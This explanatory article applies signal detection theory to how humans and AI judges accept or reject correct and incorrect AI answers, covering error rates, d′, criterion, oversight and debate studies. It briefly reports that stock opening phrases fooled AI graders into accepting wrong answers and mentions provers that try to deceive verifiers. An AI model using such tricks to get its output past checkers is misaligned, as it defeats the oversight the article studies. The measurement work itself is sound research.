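# Signal detection analysis of how judges accept and reject correct and incorrect AI answers

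## The four outcomes of judging an AI answer

Signal detection theory is a statistical framework for decisions based on imperfect evidence, such as whether a faint tone sounded or whether a scan shows a tumour. In analysing a series of right and wrong decisions, it separates how well the decider can tell the two possibilities apart from how readily the decider says yes. Experimental psychologists worked out its yes-or-no form in the 1950s. Researchers now also apply it to decisions about whether to believe an AI system's answer.

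In that setting, an AI produces an answer, and a judge, who may be a person or another AI model, must accept or reject it. The judge cannot look up the truth, but can often test parts of an argument without being able to produce the argument. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, give the example of an organizer who receives a conference schedule from a language model that claims it has no conflicts. The organizer can notice, without building another schedule, that one speaker has a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and a panel from 10:15 to 10:45. One such clash is enough to reject the claim. Accepting it is harder, because a few clean spot checks leave most of the schedule unexamined.

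Judges can see the same answer on its own, with a reasoning trace (a written account of the steps behind the answer), with key passages highlighted, or redrawn as a graph. To learn which format helps judges most, researchers usually gather answers they already know to be correct or incorrect, show them to judges in different formats, and count the verdicts.

Judgments can be sorted reliably into the four outcomes only if the researchers' answer key is right, and sometimes it isn't. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VerifierBench*, built a test for checking programs written by AI, starting from 267 tasks in existing benchmarks. They discarded 45 because the official graders had faults. Most of the 45 came from a single benchmark whose grader counted skipped tests as passed.

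### Two error rates

Take an invented set of 100 answers, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. A judge reads them all and returns these verdicts:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 72 (correct acceptance) | 8 (false rejection) | 80 |
| Wrong answers | 6 (false acceptance) | 14 (correct rejection) | 20 |
| Total | 78 | 22 | 100 |

Every verdict falls into one of the four inner cells, and two of those cells are errors. Each error has its own rate, which comes from dividing along the row:

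- False acceptance rate = wrong answers accepted ÷ all wrong answers = 6 ÷ 20 = 30%.
- False rejection rate = right answers rejected ÷ all right answers = 8 ÷ 80 = 10%.

In raw counts, the judge made more false rejections (8) than false acceptances (6), but only because there were four times as many right answers as wrong ones. The judge is three times as likely to err on a wrong answer as on a right one. Its overall score, 86 correct verdicts out of 100, doesn't show this difference.

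The other two cells add no information. A judge who rejects 10% of right answers must accept 90% of them, and a judge who accepts 30% of wrong answers must reject 70%. So two rates, one from each row, fully describe how the judge treats right and wrong answers.

A judge's false acceptance rate and false rejection rate need to be reported together, because a judge who reads none of the answers can look like an expert on either one alone. Accepting all 100 answers gives a false rejection rate of zero and a false acceptance rate of 100%. Rejecting all 100 reverses the two rates.

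Yin and colleagues found judges of this sort among programs that 19 AI models wrote to decide whether a solution to a task is valid. All 19 models' programs were better at rejecting invalid solutions than at accepting valid ones. Depending on the model, they rejected 79.2% to 96.3% of invalid solutions but accepted only 21.1% to 70.2% of valid ones. Some programs rejected invalid solutions only because they rejected every solution to their task. In the detailed records of nine models, such programs produced between 87.9% and 96.0% of the false rejections. One of them, by GPT-6-astra, checked solutions to a bank's customer-service task against a list of permitted tools. The list left out a harmless look-up that valid solutions used, and the program rejected all nine valid solutions. The benchmark's main score adds the percentage of valid solutions accepted to the percentage of invalid ones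 rejected and subtracts 100, so a program that always returns the same verdict scores zero.

The same benchmark has a less extreme case that is easier to miss. On tasks where an AI acts on a simulated environment, programs written by GPT-5.6-sol accepted only 23.0% of the valid solutions. They also accepted none of the deliberate attacks, which are invalid solutions built to get past a checker, so they would look excellent if judged on attacks alone.

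Judges that examine the answers can also lean heavily towards accepting or rejecting them. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of the automatic checkers that developers use when training AI models, reports that one language model accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones on a set of mathematics problems. Another model, AceMath-7B-RM, accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones, which shows that a judge can have both a low false acceptance rate and a very high false rejection rate. These figures can't be used to rank the two models, because the test sets differed and the wrong answers in AceMath's set were artificial corruptions.

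### How far to trust an accepted answer

Someone who receives an answer that a judge has accepted will want to know how likely it is to be wrong, which the false acceptance rate does not measure. In the invented set, the judge accepted 78 answers, of which 6 were wrong, so an accepted answer has a 7.7% chance of being wrong. The false acceptance rate is 30% because it divides the same 6 answers by the 20 wrong answers in the set instead of the 78 accepted ones.

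The two figures can differ much more, because the reliability of accepted answers depends on how many of the judged answers are wrong. Suppose the same judge, with the same error rates, sees 20 right answers and 80 wrong ones. The judge accepts 18 of the right answers and 24 of the wrong ones, so 57% of the 42 accepted answers are wrong.

In general, if *w* is the share of wrong answers, FA the false acceptance rate and FR the false rejection rate, then

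P(wrong | accepted) = *w* · FA ÷ [*w* · FA + (1 − *w*) · (1 − FR)].

This is Bayes' rule, and it is why a study of formats should report the two error rates. As long as the judge behaves the same way, those rates carry over to a different mix of answers, and anyone who knows the new mix can use them to work out the reliability of accepted answers. The 7.7% figure alone is little help in predicting how the judge would do elsewhere.

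The mix of correct and incorrect answers also affects how useful a judge appears. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) studied 37 language models as solvers and checkers of problems. They measure a checker by its "verifier gain", the proportion of accepted solutions that are correct minus the proportion of all solutions that are correct. This estimates how much more likely a user is to get a correct solution by asking the solver repeatedly until the checker accepts one. For the judge above, the gain is 92.3% − 80% = 12.3 percentage points on the first set and 42.9% − 20% = 22.9 points on the second. The judge helps more on the second set, even though the answers it accepts there are less likely to be correct, because there are more incorrect answers to filter out.

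The same arithmetic applies to rejected answers. *HALLMARK* (2026) tests tools that look for fabricated citations in papers. When about 2% of citations were fabricated, a realistic share, only about 16% of those flagged by the best independent tool, Gemini 2.5 Pro, were actually fabricated. Bayes' rule implies that the tool is roughly nine times as likely to flag a fabricated citation as a genuine one, which is respectable discrimination. But genuine citations outnumber fabricated ones 49 to 1, so most of the citations it flags are genuine. *HALLMARK* also found that varying the share of fabrications between 1% and 5% barely affected the ranking of the tools but changed how often a flag was correct.

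A promise about "the error rate" of a checked system can therefore mean two things, which Zhang and colleagues distinguish. Some methods answer only selected questions and limit the error rate among the answers they give, which corresponds to the 7.7% figure. Zhang and colleagues' own method limits the probability of accepting any given false claim, which corresponds to the 30% figure.

### Completeness and soundness

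Computer scientists met this pair of errors in the 1980s, in the theory of interactive proofs. There a prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a much weaker verifier that a statement is true, and the verifier puts questions to the prover, partly at random. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*, asked that it be possible to "prove" a true theorem and impossible to "prove" a false one, and then allowed a tiny probability of error on each side. The field calls these requirements completeness and soundness:

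- Completeness: if the statement is true and the prover is honest, the verifier accepts with probability close to 1.
- Soundness: if the statement is false, the verifier accepts with probability close to 0, whatever strategy the prover uses.

A judge with a low false rejection rate is close to complete, and a judge with a low false acceptance rate is close to sound. The second match is looser because soundness is a guarantee against even the most deceptive prover, whereas a false acceptance rate is an average over the wrong answers the researchers included. The difference can be large. *Checking the Checkers* reports that single symbols or stock opening phrases raised the average false acceptance rate to 80.6% for Llama-3-70B and 14.6% for GPT-4o.

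Neither people nor language models can meet the strict requirements outside formal domains. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) therefore relax both requirements in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, which trains models to write solutions that a smaller model can check. They want a high acceptance rate for correct solutions from a helpful prover, and a low acceptance rate for wrong solutions from a prover that is trying, within limits, to deceive.

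Their formal definition of completeness also requires the prover's answers to be correct. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, object that this mixes two properties, because a model can get some problems wrong and still give checkable proofs for others. Under the stricter definition, the 20 wrong answers in the invented set would violate completeness even if the judge made no mistakes. Kim and Lee's version requires only that the verifier accept every correct answer. This corresponds exactly to a false rejection rate of zero, and it is more useful for measuring judges.

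When human judges can make mistakes, extra checks can reduce the risk of accepting false claims but increase the risk of rejecting true ones. In the classical theory, the verifier carries out every step correctly, so repeating the whole procedure and taking a majority vote reduces both errors. Zhang and colleagues instead allow for human mistakes. In their protocol, the human accepts a claim only if it passes a series of checks, and rejects it at the first failure. Suppose that each check, done properly, exposes a false claim half the time, that the human does each check properly 95% of the time, and that the AI always supplies what a check requires. With five checks, the human accepts a false claim at most 4% of the time and a true claim at least 77% of the time. With ten checks, the maximum for false claims falls to about 0.2%, but the minimum for true claims also falls, to 60%, because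 each added check gives a tired or confused human another chance to reject a true claim.

### What counts as a "hit"

Signal detection theory's names for the four outcomes are confusing here because they depend on which verdict a researcher treats as the positive response. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) counts following correct AI advice as a hit, while *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for rejecting a flawed recommendation.

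| Outcome | "Accept" is positive (Berger and colleagues) | "Reject" is positive (Chen and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts a right answer | Hit | Correct rejection |
| Judge accepts a wrong answer | False alarm | Miss |
| Judge rejects a right answer | Miss | False alarm |
| Judge rejects a wrong answer | Correct rejection | Hit |

A "false alarm rate of 30%" therefore describes a gullible judge in one paper and an overly suspicious judge in the other. "False positive" is similarly ambiguous. *Checking the Checkers* uses it for a wrong answer that was accepted, while *HALLMARK* uses it for a genuine citation that a tool flagged.

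The choice also flips the sign of the criterion, the theory's measure of how much evidence a judge needs before giving the positive response. A positive criterion means a tendency to reject answers in Berger and colleagues' analysis and a tendency to accept them in Chen and colleagues' analysis.

From here on, we treat "accept" as the positive response. A hit is accepting a correct answer, a false alarm is accepting an incorrect one, and a positive criterion means the judge leans toward rejecting answers. We convert results from papers that use the opposite convention. Where possible, we write "false acceptance" and "false rejection" instead of "false alarm" and "miss."

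## Sensitivity and criterion in signal detection theory

Suppose the judge who accepted 72 of 80 right answers and 6 of 20 wrong ones sees the same answers in a new format, and now accepts 64 of the right ones and 3 of the wrong ones. The false acceptance rate has halved, from 30% to 15%, but the false rejection rate has doubled, from 10% to 20%. The new format may help the judge see which answers are wrong, or it may only make the judge warier of every answer.

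Chen and colleagues describe two ways that reading another AI's reasoning trace might affect an AI judge. A trace that looks rigorous might make errors harder to catch. Alternatively, its many assertions might give the judge more to doubt, so that it rejects both correct and incorrect answers more often. Distinguishing these effects requires a model of how the judge reaches its verdicts.

### Two overlapping curves

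The simplest model in signal detection theory assumes that a judge who reads an answer forms an impression of how correct it looks, and that a single number can represent this impression. Right answers tend to produce higher numbers than wrong ones, but a clumsy right answer can look less correct than a fluent wrong one.

In the model, the impressions that right answers produce form a bell-shaped normal curve. The impressions from wrong answers form a second normal curve, centred lower and equally wide. The judge cannot avoid mistakes where the two curves overlap.

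Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in units of their standard deviation. When d′ is 0, the curves coincide and the judge cannot tell right answers from wrong ones, while at a d′ of 3 the curves barely overlap.

In the model, the judge accepts every answer whose impression lies above a threshold and rejects the rest. The criterion, c, is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between the two centres. A judge with c = 0 errs at the same rate on right and wrong answers. A judge with a positive c leans toward rejecting answers, and one with a negative c leans toward accepting them.

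*Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics* (Green and Swets, 1966) is the classic statement of the theory, and *Detection Theory: A User's Guide* (Macmillan and Creelman, 1991) became a standard handbook. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) is a much-used tutorial on the calculations.

### From two error rates to d′ and c

The two acceptance rates are enough to calculate d′ and c, even though nobody can observe the curves directly. The calculation uses a function called z, which any spreadsheet has. The value z(p) is the position on a normal curve, in standard deviations above the centre, that has a share p of the curve below it. Half of the curve lies below the centre, so z(50%) = 0. About 84% lies below the point one standard deviation above the centre, so z(84%) ≈ 1, and by symmetry z(16%) ≈ −1.

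Put the halfway point at zero. The right answers then centre on +d′/2, the wrong answers on −d′/2, and the threshold sits at c. The centre of the right answers is d′/2 − c above the threshold, and this distance fixes how much of their curve the judge accepts. The same reasoning applies to the wrong answers:

- z(acceptance rate for right answers) = d′/2 − c
- z(acceptance rate for wrong answers) = −d′/2 − c

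Subtracting the second line from the first removes c. Adding them removes d′ and leaves −2c. Hence

d′ = z(acceptance rate for right answers) − z(acceptance rate for wrong answers)

c = −½ × [z(acceptance rate for right answers) + z(acceptance rate for wrong answers)]

In the original format, the judge accepted 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. Since z(90%) = 1.282 and z(30%) = −0.524, d′ is 1.282 + 0.524 = 1.81, and c is −½ × (1.282 − 0.524) = −0.38. The judge distinguishes right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with a bias toward accepting answers.

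In the new format the rates are 80% and 15%, with z values of 0.842 and −1.036, so d′ is 1.88 and c is 0.10. Sensitivity has hardly changed, while the criterion has risen by almost half a standard deviation. The small gain in d′ does not mean much, because the set contains only 20 wrong answers. If the judge had accepted one more of them, d′ would have been 1.68. On these figures, the new format made the judge more skeptical, but there is no good evidence that it made the answers easier to check.

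Some researchers describe the threshold with a different number, β, as *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) does in modeling people who work with automated classifiers. β is a likelihood ratio: how likely a right answer is to produce the impression at the threshold, divided by how likely a wrong answer is to produce it. In the equal-variance model, its natural logarithm equals d′ × c. The judge in the original format has a β of about 0.5, and so accepts even some impressions that a wrong answer is about twice as likely to produce as a right one. β can change when a format improves discrimination but leaves c the same, so c is easier to interpret when comparing formats.

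### Moving the threshold while ability stays fixed

In the next table, a weaker judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones stays fixed at d′ = 1, and only the threshold changes.

| Criterion (c) | Right answers accepted | False rejection rate | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.0 (very trusting) | 93% | 7% | 69% |
| −0.5 | 84% | 16% | 50% |
| 0 | 69% | 31% | 31% |
| +0.5 | 50% | 50% | 16% |
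| +1.0 (very skeptical) | 31% | 69% | 7% |

From the top row to the bottom, false acceptances drop from 69% to 7%, although the judge has learned nothing.

The zero point of c depends on the answers, so a judge's c can change from one test to the next even if the judge's standard does not. Suppose that, on a fixed scale of impressions, right answers centre on 2, wrong answers centre on 0, and the judge accepts anything above 1. The judge accepts 84% of right answers and 16% of wrong ones, so d′ = 2 and c = 0. If the researchers then substitute subtler wrong answers, which centre on 1, the judge still accepts 84% of right answers but now accepts 50% of wrong ones. As a result, d′ falls to 1 and c falls to −0.5, which makes the judge appear more trusting even though the threshold for accepting an answer is still 1.

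This makes it difficult in practice to compare criteria across benchmarks, as *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) argues. The paper studies whether language models recognise when an action is warranted, using a test in which a rule computes the evidence for each action. For example, a humidifier helps in a very dry room but does harm in a dangerously wet one. The boundary between "yes" and "no" is therefore the same for every model. A model's criterion on this test did not consistently predict its c on other benchmarks. In studies of formats, it is safest to compare criteria only between judges who saw the same or closely matched answers.

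### Rates of 0 and 100%

The formulas fail when a judge makes no errors of one kind. No point on a normal curve has exactly 0% or 100% of the area to its left, so z(0%) is minus infinity and z(100%) is plus infinity. A judge who rejects all 20 wrong answers would get an infinite d′, even if they also rejected most of the right ones.

In small studies, judges often have observed acceptance rates of 0 or 100%. A judge with a long-run rate of accepting 20% of wrong answers will accept none about a third of the time when shown only five. Dropping such judges would bias the analysis, because judges who discriminate well or have extreme thresholds are the most likely to have rates of 0 or 100%.

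The usual remedy is the log-linear correction, which *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of how language models tell AI-written texts from human ones, credits to Hautus (1995). It adds 0.5 to each count of acceptances and 1 to each total before calculating the rates:

corrected acceptance rate = (number accepted + 0.5) ÷ (number judged + 1)

*Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) applies the same formula to people guessing which of their teammates are AIs. If a judge accepts none of 20 wrong answers, the corrected rate is 0.5 ÷ 21, or 2.4%, and its z value is −1.98. If the same judge accepts 72 of 80 right answers, the corrected rate is 72.5 ÷ 81, or 89.5%, and d′ is 3.23.

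Researchers should correct every judge's rates, not only the extreme ones, so that all the scores come from the same calculation. The correction has little effect on scores when the rates are not extreme. For the judge in the original format, it lowers d′ from 1.81 to 1.75 and leaves c at −0.38.

The correction matters more at the top of the scale, where a perfect judge's corrected d′ depends on the size of the test. A judge who makes no mistakes on 10 right and 10 wrong answers gets a d′ of 3.38, while one who makes no mistakes on 100 of each gets 5.16. A study that used more answers for one format than for another could therefore find a difference in sensitivity caused by the correction.

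### Accuracy, confidence and calibration

Accuracy, the measure people most often mistake for sensitivity, also depends on how cautiously someone responds, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry *Signal Detection Theory* points out. Given 80 right and 20 wrong answers, the very trusting judge in the table above would judge 81% correctly and the very skeptical one 43%, although both have a d′ of 1.

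Balanced accuracy does better, but it also differs from d′. A University of Birmingham handout gives percent correct as 0.5 + (H − F)/2, where H and F are the hit and false alarm rates. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, this is balanced accuracy. Both measures subtract one acceptance rate from the other, but d′ converts the rates to z values first. The conversion gives more weight to changes near 0 and 100%. A rise from 50% to 60% adds 0.25 to z, whereas a rise from 89% to 99% adds 1.10. As a result, the judge with d′ = 1 has a balanced accuracy of 69% when c = 0 but only 62% at either end of the table.

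Balanced accuracy also cannot show whether a judge leans toward accepting or rejecting answers. Dong and colleagues report that gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64 on a benchmark for deciding when to call a software tool. One model rarely called the tool, even when it should have. The other called it on most examples, including many where it should not have, so advice that would help one model would hurt the other.

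A judge's confidence, or how sure they feel about a verdict, can change while their ability does not. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 physicians to classify recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI. The researchers lowered the AI's accuracy from 90% to 0% over four blocks of ten recordings. Half of the physicians gave their own classification before seeing the AI's. These physicians became less confident in their unaided classifications, even though the accuracy of those classifications did not decline.

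Confidence also differs from the criterion, which describes whether a judge leans toward accepting or rejecting answers. A judge who rejects many answers in a row can be very confident in those rejections.

Calibration is how closely a judge's stated confidence matches how often the judge is right. A judge who gives every answer in the 80/20 set an 80% chance of being right is perfectly calibrated, because 80% of the answers are right. That judge has zero sensitivity, however, because right and wrong answers get the same number. Conversely, a judge who gives right answers 99% and wrong ones 90% separates them perfectly but is badly overconfident about the wrong ones.

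### What the model assumes

Any two acceptance rates strictly between 0 and 100% yield some d′ and some c, so a single pair of rates cannot show that the model is wrong for a particular judge. The model assumes that the evidence lies on one dimension, that both curves are normal with equal spread, and that the threshold stays fixed.

The usual formula for d′ assumes that the evidence from right answers and from wrong answers forms two bell curves of equal width. These assumptions look doubtful for some kinds of checking. Suppose a judge looks for a definite flaw, such as a speaker booked for two sessions at once, and finds one in half of the wrong answers and never in a right one. When the judge finds no flaw, right and wrong answers look the same. If the judge also rejects 10% of these apparently clean answers out of general caution, the acceptance rates are 90% for right answers and 45%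 for wrong ones, and d′ is 1.41. If the judge rejects half of the apparently clean answers, the rates are 50% and 25%, and d′ is 0.67. The judge is equally good at finding flaws in both cases. The formula gives different values because the wrong answers fall into two groups, those in which the judge finds a flaw and those in which the judge doesn't, instead of forming one bell curve.

Unequal spread causes a similar problem. If wrong answers vary more than right ones in how convincing they look, d′ calculated from one pair of rates will change as the threshold moves, and researchers need a whole ROC curve to detect the unequal spread.

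An unstable threshold makes a judge seem worse at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge is. Suppose a judge with d′ = 1 is very trusting (c = −1) for half of the session and very skeptical (c = +1) for the other half. Over the whole session, the judge accepts 62% of right answers and 38% of wrong ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.62. Researchers get the same underestimate when they pool the verdicts of a trusting judge and a skeptical one and calculate a single d′.

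A stronger test of the theory is to shift the criterion deliberately and check whether d′ stays the same. *Represented but misread* uses two manipulations to do this, reversing the order of the answer options and telling the model that 20, 50 or 80% of the texts are AI-written. Neither adds information about any particular text, so if the theory describes the model's judgments, the model's bias may shift but its sensitivity should not.

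Dong and colleagues shifted the criterion by adding a direction to a model's internal activations, which made the model more likely to act. They then trained four models to imitate their own altered copies, and the criterion shifted with no significant change in sensitivity. This is good evidence that the criterion and sensitivity can change separately in language models, at least for decisions about when to act. It doesn't establish that the curves are normal or equally wide.

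### Applying the theory to human oversight

The European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems, but this doesn't ensure that anyone will catch the systems' mistakes. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) argue that oversight is effective only if it reliably reduces the risks of using a system, which depends on people reliably detecting its errors. They propose using signal detection theory to study whether people can.

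Langer and colleagues distinguish two reasons an overseer might fail to report an error. The overseer may be unable to tell the faulty output from a sound one, which is a failure of sensitivity. Or the overseer may notice signs of an error and still not report it, which reflects response bias, their term for what the criterion measures. Better evidence may fix the first problem but not necessarily the second. Langer and colleagues therefore consider features of the task, the system and the person that might affect sensitivity or bias.

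They count reporting an error as the positive response, so their c has the opposite sign from the one used here, while d′ is the same. An overseer who is conservative in their sense is biased against reporting errors, and so is a trusting judge.

The argument is easiest to accept for inaccurate outputs, where someone can eventually establish the truth. Langer and colleagues extend it to unfair outputs, which they also count as errors, but this requires the researcher to choose a standard of fairness. Suppose a lending system approves the same share of applicants from two groups but misjudges creditworthy applicants more often in one of them. The system is fair by one common standard and unfair by another, so an overseer who leaves its decisions alone makes a correct acceptance under the first and a false acceptance under the second. Any d′ for detecting unfairness therefore depends on the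 chosen standard, and values from studies that use different standards aren't comparable.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) treats the monitoring of AI systems as a signal detection task that depends on whether the overseer has the relevant information, notices it, and interprets it correctly. Hidden or delayed information, or a cluttered interface, would reduce sensitivity. Interpretation involves both sensitivity and criterion, since it depends on the overseer's skill and on the consequences they expect from an error or an intervention. The paper also separates monitoring from intervention. An overseer with excellent sensitivity is of little use without the authority to stop the system.

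Because d′ describes verdicts on separate outputs, it also can't measure whether an overseer notices that a whole system has got worse, which is part of some oversight. An overseer could catch a fair share of individual errors and still miss the decline. After the heart-sound experiment, only 12.5% of the physicians reported having noticed that the AI's reliability had declined. The figure rose to 37.5% when Schlicker and colleagues asked directly about changes in the system.

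*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) applied this framework in an experiment with 290 people. Participants saw sets of 16 words and decided whether a given theme was present. Some worked without AI, some received a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and some explored the evidence with an AI tool that gave no recommendation. Neither overall accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the groups. But participants in all three designs that included a recommendation had a lower criterion than those without AI, by 0.19 to 0.34. The tool without a recommendation did not significantly change the criterion. Knowledge of the task predicted sensitivity but had no effect on the criterion, so experts were as susceptible to the shift as novices.

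An analysis of accuracy alone would have missed the shift in criterion, which is the best argument for using signal detection theory. The positive response in this experiment was "the theme is present", so a lower criterion means a greater readiness to report a theme, not greater trust in the AI. Each participant judged only ten sets in training and ten in the test, so the lack of a significant difference in d′ is weak evidence that ability stayed the same. Participants in two of the recommendation designs also lowered their criterion between training and test, so pooling the two phases would violate the assumption of a stable criterion.

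Signal detection theory could also be applied to AI debate, where two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a judge picks the winner. In the essay *Can We Trust the Judge?*, Andreea Zaman observes that debate experiments have recorded human decisions only as correct or incorrect. She proposes that judges also rate the truth of each smaller claim within a debate, so that researchers can calculate a d′ for how well judges separate truthful claims from manipulative ones. Judges would also report their confidence, and a second measure, meta-d′, would show how well that confidence tracks whether they are correct.

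The essay is a proposal and reports no data. One difficulty is that claims within a debate are not independent, because a judge who decides early on that one debater is lying may reject everything that debater says. Twenty claims from one debate therefore provide less information than twenty from separate debates. Zaman also equates a d′ of 1 with about 75% correct and a d′ of 2 with about 84%, but the first figure is too high for a judge who accepts or rejects one claim at a time with a neutral threshold. That judge would be correct 69% of the time at a d′ of 1 and 84% at a d′ of 2. If the judge instead sees a true and a false claim side by side and picks the true one, the figures are about 76% and 92%.

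## How the share of wrong answers distorts pooled accuracy

A judge with a neutral criterion and a d′ of 1 gives the correct verdict 69% of the time, whatever the mix of right and wrong answers. Most judges lean toward accepting or rejecting answers, so their pooled accuracy, the percentage of all their verdicts that are correct, changes with the share of wrong answers in the test set.

If *w* is the share of wrong answers, then

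pooled accuracy = (1 − *w*) × accuracy on right answers + *w* × accuracy on wrong answers.

Pooled accuracy is an average of the judge's accuracy on right answers and on wrong ones, weighted by the share of each in the test set. As the share of wrong answers, *w*, rises from 0 to 1, pooled accuracy moves in a straight line from the judge's accuracy on right answers to the judge's accuracy on wrong ones. It falls for a trusting judge, rises for a skeptical one, and stays constant when c = 0.

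If pooled accuracy is plotted against the share of wrong answers, each format gives a straight line, and the two lines can cross. In the invented example, the judge accepted 90% of right answers and rejected 70% of wrong ones in the original format. In the new format, the judge accepted 80% of right answers and rejected 85% of wrong ones.

| Share of wrong answers | Pooled accuracy, original format | Pooled accuracy, new format |
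|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | 80.5% |
| 20% | 86% | 81% |
| 40% | 82% | 82% |
| 50% | 80% | 82.5% |
| 80% | 74% | 84% |

A researcher comparing pooled accuracy would recommend the original format if 20% of the test answers were wrong, but the new format if 50% were wrong. The recommendation changes almost entirely because the criterion differs between the formats, since d′ is almost the same in both (1.81 and 1.88).

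The crossover point is easy to calculate. If one format leads by *a* percentage points on right answers and the other leads by *b* points on wrong answers, the lines cross at

*w* = *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*).

The two formats' pooled accuracy lines cross when 10 ÷ (10 + 15), or 40%, of the answers are wrong. If one format is more accurate on both correct and wrong answers, the lines don't cross, and that format has higher pooled accuracy at every share of wrong answers. The lines always cross if the formats have equal d′ and differ only in criterion.

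Pooled accuracy changes in a straight line with the share of wrong answers only if the judge's two error rates, for accepting wrong answers and rejecting correct ones, stay the same. People sometimes become more or less suspicious as they see more wrong answers, which can change those rates and makes forecasts for a very different mix less certain.

### The veracity effect

Researchers who study lying faced this problem long before anyone asked people to check AI answers. In a typical experiment, people hear statements and say whether each one is honest. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 24,483 judges and found that they were correct 54% of the time on average. They classified 61% of truths correctly but only 47% of lies, which means they believed the other 53% of lies. These rates give a d′ of about 0.20 and a c of about −0.18, so the judges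 could barely tell truths from lies and leaned toward believing what they heard.

Levine, in *Deception and Deception Detection*, calls this gap between accuracy on truths and accuracy on lies the "veracity effect". He attributes it to truth bias, a tendency to presume that other people are honest whether or not they are. Hee Sun Park came up with the idea behind the effect, and she and Levine developed it into the Park–Levine probability model, which is the weighted average above with truths and lies in place of right and wrong answers.

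The model, applied to Bond and DePaulo's averages, predicts about 60% accuracy if one statement in ten is a lie and 48% if nine in ten are. It predicts the well-known figure of 54% when there are equal numbers of truths and lies. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025), which reanalyzes the same data, calls this equal mix "ubiquitous" in deception experiments.

The prediction has held up when researchers varied the proportion of honest messages. *The Effects of Truth-Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy*, by Levine, Clare and colleagues, reports three such experiments, with 120, 205 and 243 participants. In all three, accuracy rose linearly with the proportion of honest messages, with an average correlation of 0.61. It made no difference whether the judges took part in the conversation or only watched it.

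Some deception researchers dispute how far the model applies. *Base Rates, Deception Detection, and Deception Theory* explains that a rival account, interpersonal deception theory, holds that people are sensitive to whether someone is lying to them, and that the two camps disagree about how much live interaction weakens the effect of the mix of truths and lies. The dispute is about whether the two accuracies carry over to new conditions. It doesn't affect the weighted average, which is arithmetic for any set of verdicts already collected.

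Judges of AI answers do not always show the veracity effect. The checking programs that Yin and colleagues tested judged invalid solutions much more accurately than valid ones, so their pooled accuracy would rise with the share of invalid solutions.

### Highlighted reasoning

Highlighted chain of thought is a way of prompting a language model to show which facts its reasoning uses. The model first repeats the question with tags around the key facts, then writes its reasoning with matching tags wherever it uses one of them. The interface turns the tags into coloured highlights, so a reader can trace a step back to the question.

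Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025), in *HoT*, tested whether the highlights help people check answers. They took 60 correct and 60 incorrect highlighted responses to arithmetic and reading-comprehension questions, and removed the tags to make a plain version of each. They randomly assigned 63 students to see one of the two formats. Each student judged ten responses, with at most two minutes for each.

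The table gives their results, with d′, c and pooled accuracy calculated from the two accuracies.

| | Highlights | Plain text |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on right answers | 84.5% | 78.8% |
| Accuracy on wrong answers | 54.8% | 72.2% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.14 | 1.39 |
| Criterion (c) | −0.45 | −0.11 |
| Pooled accuracy, 50% wrong | 69.7% | 75.5% |
| Pooled accuracy, 25% wrong | 77.1% | 77.2% |
| Pooled accuracy, 10% wrong | 81.5% | 78.2% |
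| Average time per answer | 47 seconds | 62 seconds |

Highlights lower pooled accuracy by almost six points when half the answers are wrong and raise it when fewer than about 25% are. Students who saw highlights showed no sign of better discrimination. They accepted more of both the correct and the incorrect answers, which raises accuracy when most answers are correct.

Some of the wrong answers that students accepted suggest why. In one, the AI correctly took from the question that a fog bank needs 241 minutes to cover each 5 miles of an 85-mile city, but then calculated 17 times 241 as 4,100 instead of 4,097. Highlights help a reader confirm that the numbers came from the question, but not that the multiplication is correct. In another, the AI counted two field goals and missed a third, which it also hadn't highlighted.

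Nguyen and colleagues warn that averaging over right and wrong answers could mislead, and they report the two accuracies separately. They also list better user accuracy among their main findings, but that result is an extrapolation. In the experiment itself, pooled accuracy was lower with highlights. For the extrapolation, they took the students' accuracies on right and wrong answers from the experiment and weighted them by the AI's actual accuracy on each of 17 datasets. Estimated accuracy was on average 3.33 points higher with highlights.

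Part of this lead comes from the AI's accuracy rather than from checking, because the prompting method also makes the AI more accurate and the extrapolation uses a lower share of wrong answers for highlights than for plain text. The published estimates for plain text imply that about 13% of those answers were wrong. Using that share for both formats reduces the lead to about 2.7 points. On SpartQA, a set of spatial puzzles on which all five AI models made many more mistakes, accuracy was 0.5 to 3.3 points lower with highlights than with plain text, even with the lower share of wrong answers for highlights.

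The crossover at 25% is also much less certain than it looks, because accuracy varied widely between students. On wrong answers, the standard deviation was 30 points with highlights and 22 without. On right answers, it was 20 with highlights and 28 without. Each student saw only about five answers of each kind, so chance alone would produce a standard deviation of roughly 16 to 22 points.

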